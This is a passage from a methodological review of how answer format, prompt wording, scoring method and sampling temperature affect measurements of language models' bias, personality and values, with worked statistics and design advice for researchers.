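They also gave 60 people both versions and two other rewordings. Scores agreed closely across the four versions, with intraclass correlations between 0.88 and 0.93 for the five traits, where 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that models are much more sensitive to wording than people are. This may be true, but the statistics for the two groups aren't comparable. The researchers used a form of the correlation that ignores any shift affecting everybody equally, so it would have stayed the same if the blank had raised each person's extraversion by five points. For the models, they compared average scores, which would show such a shift. The people also completed every version within a day and may have remembered their answers, while each run of a model had no memory of earlier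 runs.

### Rankings of models

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing the answer format may change how models rank on bias. This matters even to a researcher who could accept a change in average scores because they only want to know which model is the most biased. The study compared multiple choice, Likert items and open answers on 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one question, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The multiple-choice options are the boy, the girl and "undetermined". In half of the questions, the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, so "undetermined" is correct.

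For these ambiguous questions, the bias score is

score = (1 − a) × (2b − 1),

where a is the share of answers that are correctly "undetermined" and b is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. The table gives the scores as percentages. A score of 100 would mean that the model always gave the stereotyped answer, and 0 means no overall bias.

| Model | Multiple choice | Likert | Open answer |
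|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 |

Mistral is the most biased model in multiple choice and the least biased in open answers, while Gemma shifts in the opposite direction. Option order changed some of Mistral's multiple-choice scores fourfold, but it can't explain these differences between formats because the researchers averaged over all six orders.

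The formula explains the reversal. In multiple choice, Mistral failed to answer "undetermined" 36.5% of the time. Dividing 16.4 by 36.5 gives 0.45 for 2b − 1, so about 72% of its wrong answers fitted the stereotype. In open answers, it was wrong only 2.5% of the time, but about 78% of those answers fitted the stereotype. Mistral's score fell because it named somebody far less often, even though those answers leaned slightly more towards the stereotype. Gemma named somebody more often in open answers (33.7% of the time, up from 21%), but with a weaker lean towards the stereotype (64%, down from 76%). If we ranked the models by b alone, Mistral would be the most biased of the three in open answers, but that ranking is shaky because Mistral's figure rests on about 90 answers out of 3,600.

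Mistral's caution is more appropriate for some questions than others. When one passage stated that the boy was scared of failing because maths was too hard, Mistral still wrote that the information didn't directly indicate that he was bad at maths. Merzlyakova and colleagues used another language model to sort the open answers. It put refusals, hedges and recognition of ambiguity into the same category, and occasionally misclassified answers that did name somebody. They therefore describe the lower scores as reduced measured bias, which may not mean that the model is less biased.

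The Likert scores are also low because strong ratings in opposite directions cancelled each other out. Gemma's score was close to zero, even though 24.4% of its ratings leaned strongly towards the stereotype. Merzlyakova and colleagues interpret this as polarisation, but it could also happen without bias. Each question produced one statement about the male character and one about the female character. A model that strongly disagreed with both because the passage supported neither would get one strongly stereotyped score and one strongly counter-stereotyped score. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish biased disagreement from rejection of the premise.

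They found another reversal when they compared the models' answers to 158 survey questions about gender with those of American respondents. Mistral's answers were the closest to the human ones in multiple choice and the furthest away with Likert items, while Gemma's were the reverse. Some of this comes from how the Likert answers were scored. The model rated each option separately, and the researchers rescaled the average ratings to sum to 100%. Suppose a model rates three options at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Rescaling gives 45%, 30% and 25%. If asked to pick one option, the same model might pick the first every time, which gives 100%, 0% and 0%. People's answers are usually spread across the options, so the rescaled ratings will tend to look more human.

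The study covers only three fairly small models, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. Free text can also make an effect look larger. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kabir and co-authors in which effects on cultural alignment became stronger without a closed list of options. Researchers therefore can't use a standard correction to convert multiple-choice scores into open-answer scores.

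### The order of a model's values

The lowest agreement between formats comes from *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), which compared ratings, choices and open answers in 35 model configurations (models with fixed settings). It used 5,144 situations from four existing collections, covering everyday dilemmas, moral choices and the use of AI. For each situation, a model rated several written responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs (in both orders), and wrote a short answer without seeing any options. Each model also completed a 40-item values questionnaire. The researchers then ranked ten values, including benevolence, security and power, for each model and format.

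| Comparison | Same situations? | Configurations | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | Yes | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choices and open answers | Yes | 23 | 0.50 |
| Ratings and open answers | Yes | 18 | 0.44 |
| Questionnaire and open answers | No | 14 | 0.04 |

The last figure, 0.0367 before rounding, comes from comparing two different tasks. The questionnaire describes people with various priorities and asks how similar the model is to them, while the open answers give advice about particular situations. Chetvergov and colleagues say they expected almost no relationship, because the two tasks share no items. The figure therefore does not by itself show that questionnaires are uninformative about what models write.

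Values can rank differently when the two formats cover different content. For example, universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, ranked second on average in the questionnaire but ninth in the open answers. The main scoring system found it in only 4.5% of the open answers, and almost all of those supported it. It probably ranked low because the situations rarely called for it, not because the models opposed it.

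The correlations for the same situations are a fairer test of format, and they are clearly higher. However, each one compares two rankings of only ten values. Two unrelated rankings of ten items have an expected correlation of zero with a standard deviation of 1/√9, or about 0.33, so 0.44 for a single model could easily be chance. The correlation between choices and open answers was positive in all 23 configurations, and this consistency is better evidence than any single correlation.

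The gap between 0.73 and 0.44 also overstates how much changes when a model writes freely. The profiles for ratings and choices both come from the same written responses, so any scoring mistake affects both in the same way. The open answers are new texts with new scoring errors, and the main scoring system detected no values in almost half of them. No model met the coverage standard the researchers had set, and they don't claim that any model has the same value profile in ratings and open answers.

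The scoring method could even change which values ranked highest. One of the five methods, which counts how often a value appears, ranked universalism first in the open answers. Another, which measures how far the text supports a value, ranked it in the bottom two. Both are reasonable measures, but a researcher who used only one would not know how much the result depended on that choice.

The comparisons that need no value scoring are easier to interpret. In the ten configurations that passed all the researchers' checks, models chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Chetvergov and colleagues also showed each model its own open answer beside the listed responses. All 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own answer, usually by a wide margin. The listed responses evidently left out what the models would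 rather have said, although a model's own answer may also win because it is more detailed or in a familiar style.

In one example, the three formats produced different answers, but a sensible friend might endorse all of them. Asked about a situation involving divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and finding support, but chose a different response in pairwise comparisons. When it answered in its own words, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources.

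### What a disagreement can show

The two formats may give different results because they measure different things, because the scoring is inaccurate, or because the model has no stable tendency. We can't tell which from a low correlation alone.

Scoring error and unstable answers both lower a correlation by making the measurements less reliable. In the standard theory of tests, if the errors in the two measurements are independent,

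observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Suppose the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and the scores from open answers have a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.77 would then appear as 0.44, the figure for ratings and open answers in *STONIC*. These reliabilities are invented, but they show that a middling correlation is compatible with two formats that largely agree. A correlation of 0.04 is harder to explain this way. With the same reliabilities, the true correlation would still be only about 0.07.

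How much error a judge adds depends on the text. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that ten models' own ratings on a values questionnaire correlated at 0.874, on average, with the ratings GPT-4o assigned as a judge. This is a check on scoring, not evidence that two formats agree. Free text about a complicated situation is harder to judge. Chetvergov and colleagues had 200 open answers labelled three times each, and the labels agreed only moderately on which values were present (Fleiss's kappa 0.415).

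The most useful check is whether each format gives consistent results on its own, before the two are compared. A researcher can split each format's questions into two halves and see whether the halves rank the models similarly. If the halves correlate at 0.9 within each format but the two formats correlate at only 0.1, each format measures something repeatable, but they measure different things. If the halves of the open questions correlate at only 0.2, the comparison between formats is not very informative. Having people carefully code the same answers can then help to locate the problem. If the halves now agree, the original scoring was at fault. If they still disagree, the models probably answer differently from one question to the next.

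A repeatable difference between the formats may not involve values or personality. The one-way switch from agreement to disagreement in the political experiment could come from a consistent habit of agreeing with listed statements. Using reverse-keyed propositions, such as "the freer the market, the less free the people", in both formats would expose such a habit.

Röttger and colleagues also found that the stability of a model's opinions varied by proposition. The models took the same side on some propositions however they were asked, while on others their answers looked more like draws from a range of opinions. An average over all 62 propositions hides this difference. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting of the test, so a researcher might report that a model opposes a policy when writing blog posts, but not that it opposes the policy in general.

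If the two formats disagree, that doesn't show which one is right. Open questions like those of Zheng and colleagues avoid option-order bias, but they need a judge and make it easier for the model to avoid answering, both of which can change the score. Agreement doesn't prove that both formats are right, because a model that presents itself as kind in every format will get consistent scores whether or not it treats users kindly.

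### How to test open stems directly

*Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (2022) converted a 50-item Big Five questionnaire into what it called a sentence completion format for two early models, BERT and GPT-2. Each item had a blank with a list of possible answers, not an open stem. The researchers calculated the probability of the whole sentence with each answer and took the most probable one. *GenPT* does use open stems, but it pools them with other tasks.

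A direct test would change only whether the model sees a list of endings. The researcher first collects several hundred endings to "When I enter a room, I", using the same instruction throughout. Coders who don't know which model wrote them sort the endings into groups, and the researcher picks a typical ending from each of the largest groups. The model then receives the same stem with these endings as options, plus "something else", in balanced orders.

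Suppose 50% of a model's open endings are about looking for a friend, 30% about finding a quiet seat and 20% about other things. If the model picks the friend from the list 80% of the time, the list has changed the result, because the stem and the categories are the same in both conditions. With 400 open endings, the margin of error on the 50% is about 5 points, so sampling alone would not produce a 30-point gap. Coders' errors could still explain part of the gap, and the researcher can check this by having a second group of coders sort the same endings.

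Adding a Likert item, such as "When I enter a room, I look for someone I know", would show whether the answer changes again when the model rates a statement instead of choosing an ending. Repeating the procedure with 20 or more stems and several models would also help, because one stem can show that a list of endings changes the answer but not whether sociable models still score as more sociable than the others.

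## Measuring and controlling prompt sensitivity

A researcher who uses only one prompt can't tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the wording. Prompt sensitivity is how much a result changes when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. To measure it, the researcher must first decide which changes preserve the meaning, which is harder for sentence stems than for questionnaires.

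### What can change

| What changes | Example | Questionnaire | Open stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Rate how accurate this is" or "Say how far you agree" | Affected | Affected if the model needs an instruction |
| Layout of the template | Options labelled with letters or numbers, before or after the item | Affected | Little to vary, since there are no options |
| Wording of the item or stem | "I keep my promises" or "I do what I say I will do" | Affected | Often creates a different stem |
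| Punctuation and spacing | A colon or a question mark before the answer | Affected | Affected, especially at the end of the stem |
| Language | English or Russian | Affected | Affected, and the grammar may change too |
| Assigned role | Adviser or judge | Affected | Affected |
| Preceding context | An earlier conversation about cooking or politics | Affected | Affected |

A change of language, role or context also alters the situation, so a different answer may be reasonable. For example, a model might reasonably write more formally as a lawyer than as a friend. But these changes still matter for claims about what a model values in general. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models in five settings, such as writing a news article or a video script, and found that the models' preferences shifted substantially between settings. In *PTCBENCH* (2026),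 models' personality scores hardly varied over five repeats under neutral conditions but moved when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or event.

Even an unrelated conversation can change how a model then answers a questionnaire. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played characters, chatted about various topics and then completed a values questionnaire. The paper reports that the characters' scores correlated at only 0.15 to 0.50 between topics, depending on the model. For comparison, it gives a correlation of 0.57 for children who answered at age 10 and again at 12.

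### When a new wording makes a new stem

"We are" and "Our group is" have similar meanings but invite different sentences. After "We are", a model can write as a company, a couple or a nation, or continue with a verb, as in "We are moving to Leeds". "Our group is" rules out most of these and invites a description of the group, such as its size or purpose. If the share of positive endings falls from 45% to 35% when the prompt changes from the first to the second, the model may be sensitive to wording, or it may write less positively about the kind of "we" that calls itself a group. Rewording a questionnaire item is less risky because the answer options can stay the same.

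Researchers should keep the stem fixed and vary the text around it, such as the instruction or the context sentence. Rewordings of the stem are still useful, but researchers should treat them as extra stems and report them separately. When comparing a pair of stems, they should reword both in the same way, for example as "Our group is" and "Their group is". They can then check whether the gap between "us" and "them" remains, as it did when Hu and colleagues tried "We typically" and "They typically".

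Many studies have measured paraphrase sensitivity for questionnaires, but none appears to have done the same for open stems. The nearest evidence comes from *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores how unusual it is. *AlienBench* tested five rewordings of the request, with ten responses per model for each. Most pairs of wordings ranked the models more similarly than would be expected by chance. One rewording says that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which arguably discourages models from inventing a machine or an artificial being, so rewording can change the meaning of an open request as easily as that of a stem.

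### Three measures of sensitivity

Suppose a model answers five items under three templates, and each answer is either high (H) or low (L) on sociability.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Same answer throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | H | H | H | Yes |
| Item 2 | H | L | H | No |
| Item 3 | L | H | L | No |
| Item 4 | L | L | L | Yes |
| Item 5 | H | H | L | No |
| Share of high answers | 60% | 60% | 40% | |

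The simplest measure is the share of items whose answer changes. Lee and colleagues use it for TRAIT, their test made of requests for advice:

prompt sensitivity = 1 − (1/n) × Σ sᵢ

Here n is the number of items, and sᵢ is 1 if item i gets the same answer under all three templates and 0 otherwise. In the example, two of the five items are stable, so the sensitivity is 1 − 2/5, or 60%.

This measure rises with the number of templates, because each one gives the answer another chance to change. On the Big Five part of TRAIT, averaged over eight models, 31.6% of answers changed across three templates and 24.5% changed when the researchers paraphrased the item once. The first figure is higher because it covers three pairs of prompts instead of one. When a high-or-low answer changes among three templates, one answer differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs differ. The rate per pair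 is therefore two-thirds of 31.6%, or about 21%, slightly lower than the rate for paraphrasing.

The second measure is the range of scores, which is 20 points in the example. The range can hide changes to single items. Templates 1 and 2 give the same score even though the answers to items 2 and 3 differ, because the changes cancel out. A range also shows when an average is misleading. GPT-3.5 chose options high in neuroticism in 24.2%, 25.8% and 59.2% of TRAIT's scenarios under the three templates. The average of 36.4% isn't close to any of them. GPT-4's scores ranged only from 23.0% to 27.0%.

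A researcher who only wants to compare models can measure whether the templates rank them in the same order. The usual statistic is Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. With m templates, n models and no ties,

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n)).

To find S, we add up each model's ranks, subtract the average total from each total, square the differences and add the squares. Suppose three templates rank four models as follows.

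| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35, and W = 420/540, or 0.78. Random rankings have an expected W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three templates and 0.50 for two, so W can look high even when the templates agree little. Converting W to the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), corrects for this and gives 0.67 here.

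### The early questionnaire studies

The first studies of how templates affect personality test scores used models that are now several generations old. Gupta and colleagues took three templates from earlier papers and gave the same 300 Big Five items to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models. One template labelled the options with letters, another numbered them, and the third asked for a score from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's openness score was 4.48 with the first template, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third. Among the Llama models, 37 of the 45 comparisons between templates showed a statistically significant difference.

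All five of ChatGPT's trait scores, including neuroticism, fell from the first template to the second and again to the third. This looks more like a change in how the model used the scale than in the personality it described. But the templates differed in several ways, including where the statement appeared and the words for agreement, so the experiment doesn't show which difference lowered the scores.

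In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 psychological instruments to 17 models, changing one detail at a time. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon cut the average share of valid answers from 89% to 65%. Adding a single space after the colon cut Llama 2 13B's share from 100% to zero, probably because many models store a word and the space before it as one token, so text that stops after a space is unusual for them. A stem should therefore end without a trailing space.

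Shu and colleagues also reversed the meaning of each question, which should reverse the answer. Ten of the 15 models they tested reversed their answers at about the rate expected by chance or below it. A model that always answers "yes" is perfectly stable across templates, so stability is only reassuring if the questionnaire includes reverse-keyed items.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5 2,500 versions of the Big Five Inventory, combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders. The model's scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across the versions, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. About 3% of the versions gave outliers, nearly all of them in Arabic or Chinese with numbered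 options in descending order.

The comparison with people makes the model look more stable than it is, because it sets the spread of one model's scores against the spread between different people. One person's scores on two wordings of the same test would presumably differ much less than two strangers' scores do. A standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 is also large when comparing two models with one prompt each, since the wording could easily produce a gap of half a point. Huang and colleagues did find far more stability than the earlier experiment had, even though their instructions included versions of the same three templates. One difference is that they showed the model 17 to 27 items at a time instead of one.

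### Are newer models steadier?

Some newer models are less sensitive to prompt wording, but size, training and the way researchers read the answers all affect the result. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* tested models on several questionnaires, using two instructions with the same meaning. The scored answers of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini changed relatively little. Other models' answers changed more, in some cases more in one language than in another. Scores changed most on a questionnaire about moral values. On the Big Five questionnaire, the instruction had more effect on how often models answered "N/A". A researcher who drops those answers before comparing the prompts will therefore miss part of the sensitivity.

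*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found stable averages. It asks models what they would protect in an emergency, for example a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Across 262 questions and their paraphrases, none of the four models tested showed a reliable shift in how often it put the living subject first.

Small open models are still very sensitive to prompt wording. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models played five characters and completed the Big Five Inventory and a test of darker traits. For each character and item, the researchers combined five wordings of the character's description, five instructions, five wordings of the item and five sets of option labels, giving 625 prompts that should all mean the same thing.

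The study measured the distance between two prompts as how far probability had to move along the five-point rating scale to turn one prompt's distribution into the other's. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and another splits it equally between 3 and 4, the distance is half a point. On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between two equivalent prompts was between 0.50 and 1.05 points. The instruction and the option labels usually caused larger shifts than the wording of the item or the character. For some items, even the largest models' answers depended more on these details of the prompt than on which of the five characters the model was playing.

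Larger models weren't always steadier. The average distance fell from 1.05 to 0.58 between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 between the smallest and largest Ministral models. A small shift can also mean that a model failed to process part of the prompt. Schwager and colleagues conclude that this happened with Llama 3.2 1B, which hardly reacted to some parts of the prompt.

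Larger models also show some prompt sensitivity. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five templates and found that its measure of whose opinions a model shares depended to some extent on the template. Reversing the options caused the most disagreement in all three instruction-tuned models it tested.

Prompt sensitivity may depend on the test format as well as the model. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models five versions of each prompt. Scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. This comparison is shaky because two tasks with the same absolute spread will have different percentages if their average scores differ. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that questionnaire scores drifted under rewriting, while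 open-ended methods were unstable for some traits but less consistently than questionnaires. Neither result is about open stems, so they only weakly support the idea that stems would be steadier.

### Is rigid scoring partly to blame?

Most research on prompt sensitivity uses exam questions, where the effects can be large. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a 45-point gap between Llama 2 70B's scores with its best and worst prompts.

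Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods cause much of the measured prompt sensitivity. A method that accepts only certain words, or that compares the probabilities of the listed options, may mark a right answer as wrong when a new template leads the model to phrase it differently. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six sets of exam questions, and scored answers both with the usual methods and with an LLM judge that was given the correct answer. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual scoring. With the judge, it was about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. For the four models scored both ways, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under the usual scoring to 0.92 with the judge.

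The wording still affected whether some answers were right, even though the models' overall scores hardly moved. Human annotators read answers to 300 of the questions and found that the models got 73% of these questions right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template.

Some of the prompt sensitivity seen in questionnaires probably also comes from how answers are scored. Shu and colleagues counted an answer as valid only if its first token was one of the permitted words, and Schwager and colleagues read token probabilities. For larger models, Ahnert and colleagues found constrained choice much more stable than first-token probabilities. But better scoring doesn't remove all of this sensitivity, since models still contradicted themselves in the open answers that Röttger and colleagues collected.

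Exams are also easier for an LLM judge to grade, because it only has to compare each answer with the correct one. Questions about values have no correct answer, and the judge's own prompt is another source of variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how judge prompts differ, for example in whether they say "act as a judge" or list the criteria as bullet points.

### When scores move but rankings hold

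Models' absolute scores can change a great deal while their ranking stays roughly the same. The fullest example is GYROval, a test of cultural values that Didenko and colleagues published in September 2026. It has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half of the scenarios contrast religious or traditional authority with secular views, and the other half contrast obedience with personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its choices that favour the secular or freedom-minded option. Twenty models each answered every scenario at least 30 times at a temperature of zero.

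The scenarios cover seven themes and put the model in four roles. On average, the models chose the secular or freedom-minded option 57.3% of the time when acting as a person's agent and 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The theme mattered nearly as much as the role, with averages ranging from 54.9% for science to 75.6% for family.

The table shows how well the models kept their order. W for chance is the expected value if the rankings were random.

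| What changed | Models | W, obedience and freedom | W, sacred and secular | W for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 20 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Theme | 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Language (English or Russian) | 11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Temperature | 11 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

All these values are well above chance, but the ranking was only partly stable when the role changed. A W of 0.51 across four roles corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.35. The order was more stable at the extremes than in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, while T-Lite was 19th in one role and fourth in another on the scale from obedience to freedom. The role also affected some models more than others. On the same scale, DeepSeek v3.2's score varied by 7 points between roles and GigaChat 2 Max's by 46.

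Part of the change in rankings between roles comes from the scenarios, because each combination of role, theme and value has its own scenario. Didenko and colleagues estimated that if only the scenarios mattered, the average rank correlation would be 0.80 for the obedience and freedom scale and 0.56 for the other scale. The observed values were 0.65 and 0.35. Differences between scenarios affect the language comparison less because the scenarios were direct translations. Switching to Russian changed the average model's score by about 3 points on one scale and 4 on the other.

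The design may also make the rankings look more stable than they are. The options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or freedom-minded option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would score higher in every role and theme, which would help it keep its rank. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but the researchers no longer have the details needed to judge how small an effect it could have detected.

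GYROval therefore supports the claim that one model is more freedom-minded than another when they are near opposite ends of the ranking. It doesn't support ranking two models in the middle, or calling a model "70% freedom-minded" without stating which roles and themes produced the figure. It also doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing, since Didenko and colleagues never changed the wording of the prompt.

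Rewording a prompt can change how models rank against each other. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested 20 models on paraphrased instructions and argues against relying on a single prompt. According to Didenko and colleagues, Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was below 0.55 in ten of the paper's 25 tasks. They also report that 15 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases that tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

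Rankings also change more easily when the models' scores are close together. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports an average W of 0.66 for nine models ranked in five settings by the emotions and personality traits in their free text. It concludes that the rankings depended on the setting, but Didenko and colleagues drew a more positive conclusion from similar values. The nine models' Big Five scores never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points, so tiny changes could reorder them, whereas GYROval's models were spread over almost 29 points.

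### Designing a study around several prompts

The researcher should write the paraphrases before seeing any results. On an exam, accuracy gives some reason to prefer one prompt to another, but Gupta and colleagues point out that a personality test has no correct answer, so the results can't show that a template is wrong. A researcher who drops an "unclear" template after seeing an odd score may be dropping the evidence of sensitivity.

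The next step is to check that the paraphrases keep the meaning. Lee and colleagues used text-similarity software, which matched 98.3% of the paraphrased options to the right original out of four. This test only shows that a paraphrase is more similar to its original than to the other options, so "I often worry" would pass as a paraphrase of "I sometimes worry". *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used a stricter procedure. A language model rewrote each of 285 questions once, two judges checked each rewrite against a list of criteria, and the researchers excluded it if either judge found that it failed any criterion. They didn't repair rejected rewrites or choose between rewrites by looking at the tested models' answers.

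Paraphrasing items from an established survey can add noise. Didenko and colleagues describe work by Nguyen and Ahmad in which returning to the survey's original wording cut the noise-to-signal ratio for the least stable item from 1.45 to 0.95. It is sensible to keep the original wording as one of the versions and report its results separately, especially if the study compares models with people.

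To sample templates, the researcher can list several acceptable versions of each part of the prompt, such as the instruction, the labels and the position of the item, and combine them at random. Hand-picked templates tend to resemble each other, so the spread of results across them will be too small. Every template should be used with every item or stem. If template 1 is used only with items about parties and template 2 only with items about work, a difference in results could come from the templates or the items. Varying one part at a time isn't enough, because the parts interact. Schwager and colleagues couldn't attribute much of the variation in their experiment to any single part of the prompt.

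The report should then give the average over templates, the lowest and highest scores, and the share of items that changed. The lowest and highest scores alone can make a solid conclusion look weak, as this invented comparison of two models' sociability scores shows.

| Template | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
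| 4 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Each model's scores vary by about a point across the four templates, three times the average difference between the models, but model A scores higher under every template. The templates raise or lower both models' scores together, so the models should be compared within each template. Four templates are too few to establish a real difference. If either model were equally likely to score higher under each template, the same model would lead under all four one time in eight, compared with one time in 512 for ten templates.

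The same check works for a gap between two stems, such as "We are" and "They are". If the gap reverses under some templates, the researcher should report how many and look for what those templates have in common. For example, if the gap reverses only when the context sentence comes from a company's website, the finding is about how the model writes for companies.

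## Measuring sampling variance and planning the number of runs

One completion is a single draw from the distribution of endings a model could give to a stem. If a model completes "When I enter a room, I" with a sociable ending half the time, a single run will make it look either fully sociable or not sociable at all.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the value that unlimited runs would give. For a share p estimated from n independent runs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true share is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points after ten runs, 5 after 100 and 2.5 after 400.

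### Why open text usually needs more runs

Reading the token probabilities of a one-token answer eliminates sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for any test in which the model doesn't reason before answering. Other errors remain, such as the effect of option layout that Ahnert and colleagues found.

An open stem has too many possible endings to list, so the researcher has to sample them. Scoring each ending as 0 or 1 also makes the data noisy. If half the endings are sociable, the scores have a standard deviation of half the scale, compared with about a quarter of the scale for the Likert item in the first section, which has an expected rating of 3.95. The researcher would therefore need about four times as many endings as ratings to reach the same precision relative to the scale.

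Some models need fewer runs than this suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) collected 50 open answers per prompt from each of 38 models and found that each model's answers were close to one another in meaning. Models also differ in how much they repeat themselves. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle. Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas were unique.

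### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Temperature zero reduces the spread between runs only by replacing the distribution with a single output. That output is the most likely one when the answer is a single token, but not always when the answer is longer, because the software picks the most likely token at each step. In the earlier example of full-option probabilities, it would produce "Strongly agree", which had a probability of 28%, although "Agree" had a probability of 35%.

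Miller shows why setting the temperature to zero can make a measurement worse. Suppose a model answers each item "agree" with some probability x, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so the variance of x across items is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. At temperature zero, the half of the items with x above 1/2 always score 1 and the other half always score 0, so the variance between items triples to 1/4.

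A single answer per item at temperature 1 also has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the items and 1/6 from sampling. One run at temperature 1 is therefore no noisier than one run at temperature zero. Repeating the run at temperature 1 reduces the sampling variance, but at temperature zero only adding items can reduce the error. With K answers per item at temperature 1, the variance of the average falls to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-answer value, which is 67% with two answers, 50% with four, and never less than 33%.

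Temperature zero can also shift the average. If the items' probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the true average is 67%, but three-quarters of them round up to 1 and the rest round down to 0, so the score becomes 75%.

How much the choice of temperature matters depends on how one-sided the answers are. Didenko and colleagues compared temperature zero with the developers' recommended temperatures for 11 models on their forced-choice test of cultural values, and found no significant difference for any model. We would expect this if the models strongly favoured one option in most scenarios, because an option chosen 97% of the time at the recommended temperature would be chosen 100% of the time at temperature zero, which is a small change. Endings to an open sentence stem are less likely to be so one-sided.

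Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical output from a hosted model. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly alter the arithmetic. Didenko and colleagues describe a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 matched once the lab used software that does the same arithmetic regardless of batch size. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) cites accuracy scores with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points between runs at temperature zero.

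Miller advises researchers to use temperature zero only to study how the model behaves at that temperature, and otherwise to use the temperature of interest and reduce sampling error with repeated sampling or token probabilities.

### The error in an average score

The average score also depends on which stems and templates the researcher happened to choose. Suppose a study uses S stems, puts each one into the same T templates, and runs every combination R times. Ignoring interactions, the variance of the average score is

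V = a/S + b/T + c/(S × T × R).

Here a is the variance between stems, b is the variance between templates, and c is the variance between runs of the same prompt. The standard error is the square root of V. R appears only in the last term, so repeating runs can't reduce the error from having few stems or templates.

In an invented example with endings scored 0 or 1, a = 0.04, b = 0.01 and c = 0.20. These sum to 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no score that averages 50%. With 20 stems, 10 templates and 30 repeats, V is 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.00003, so the standard error is 0.055 and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 11 percentage points either way.

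A researcher who treated all 6,000 outputs as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.25/6,000), or 0.0065, which is less than an eighth of the correct value. The confidence interval would then extend only 1.3 percentage points either way.

The table shows three ways to spend 600 outputs.

| Stems | Templates | Repeats | a/S | b/T | c/600 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
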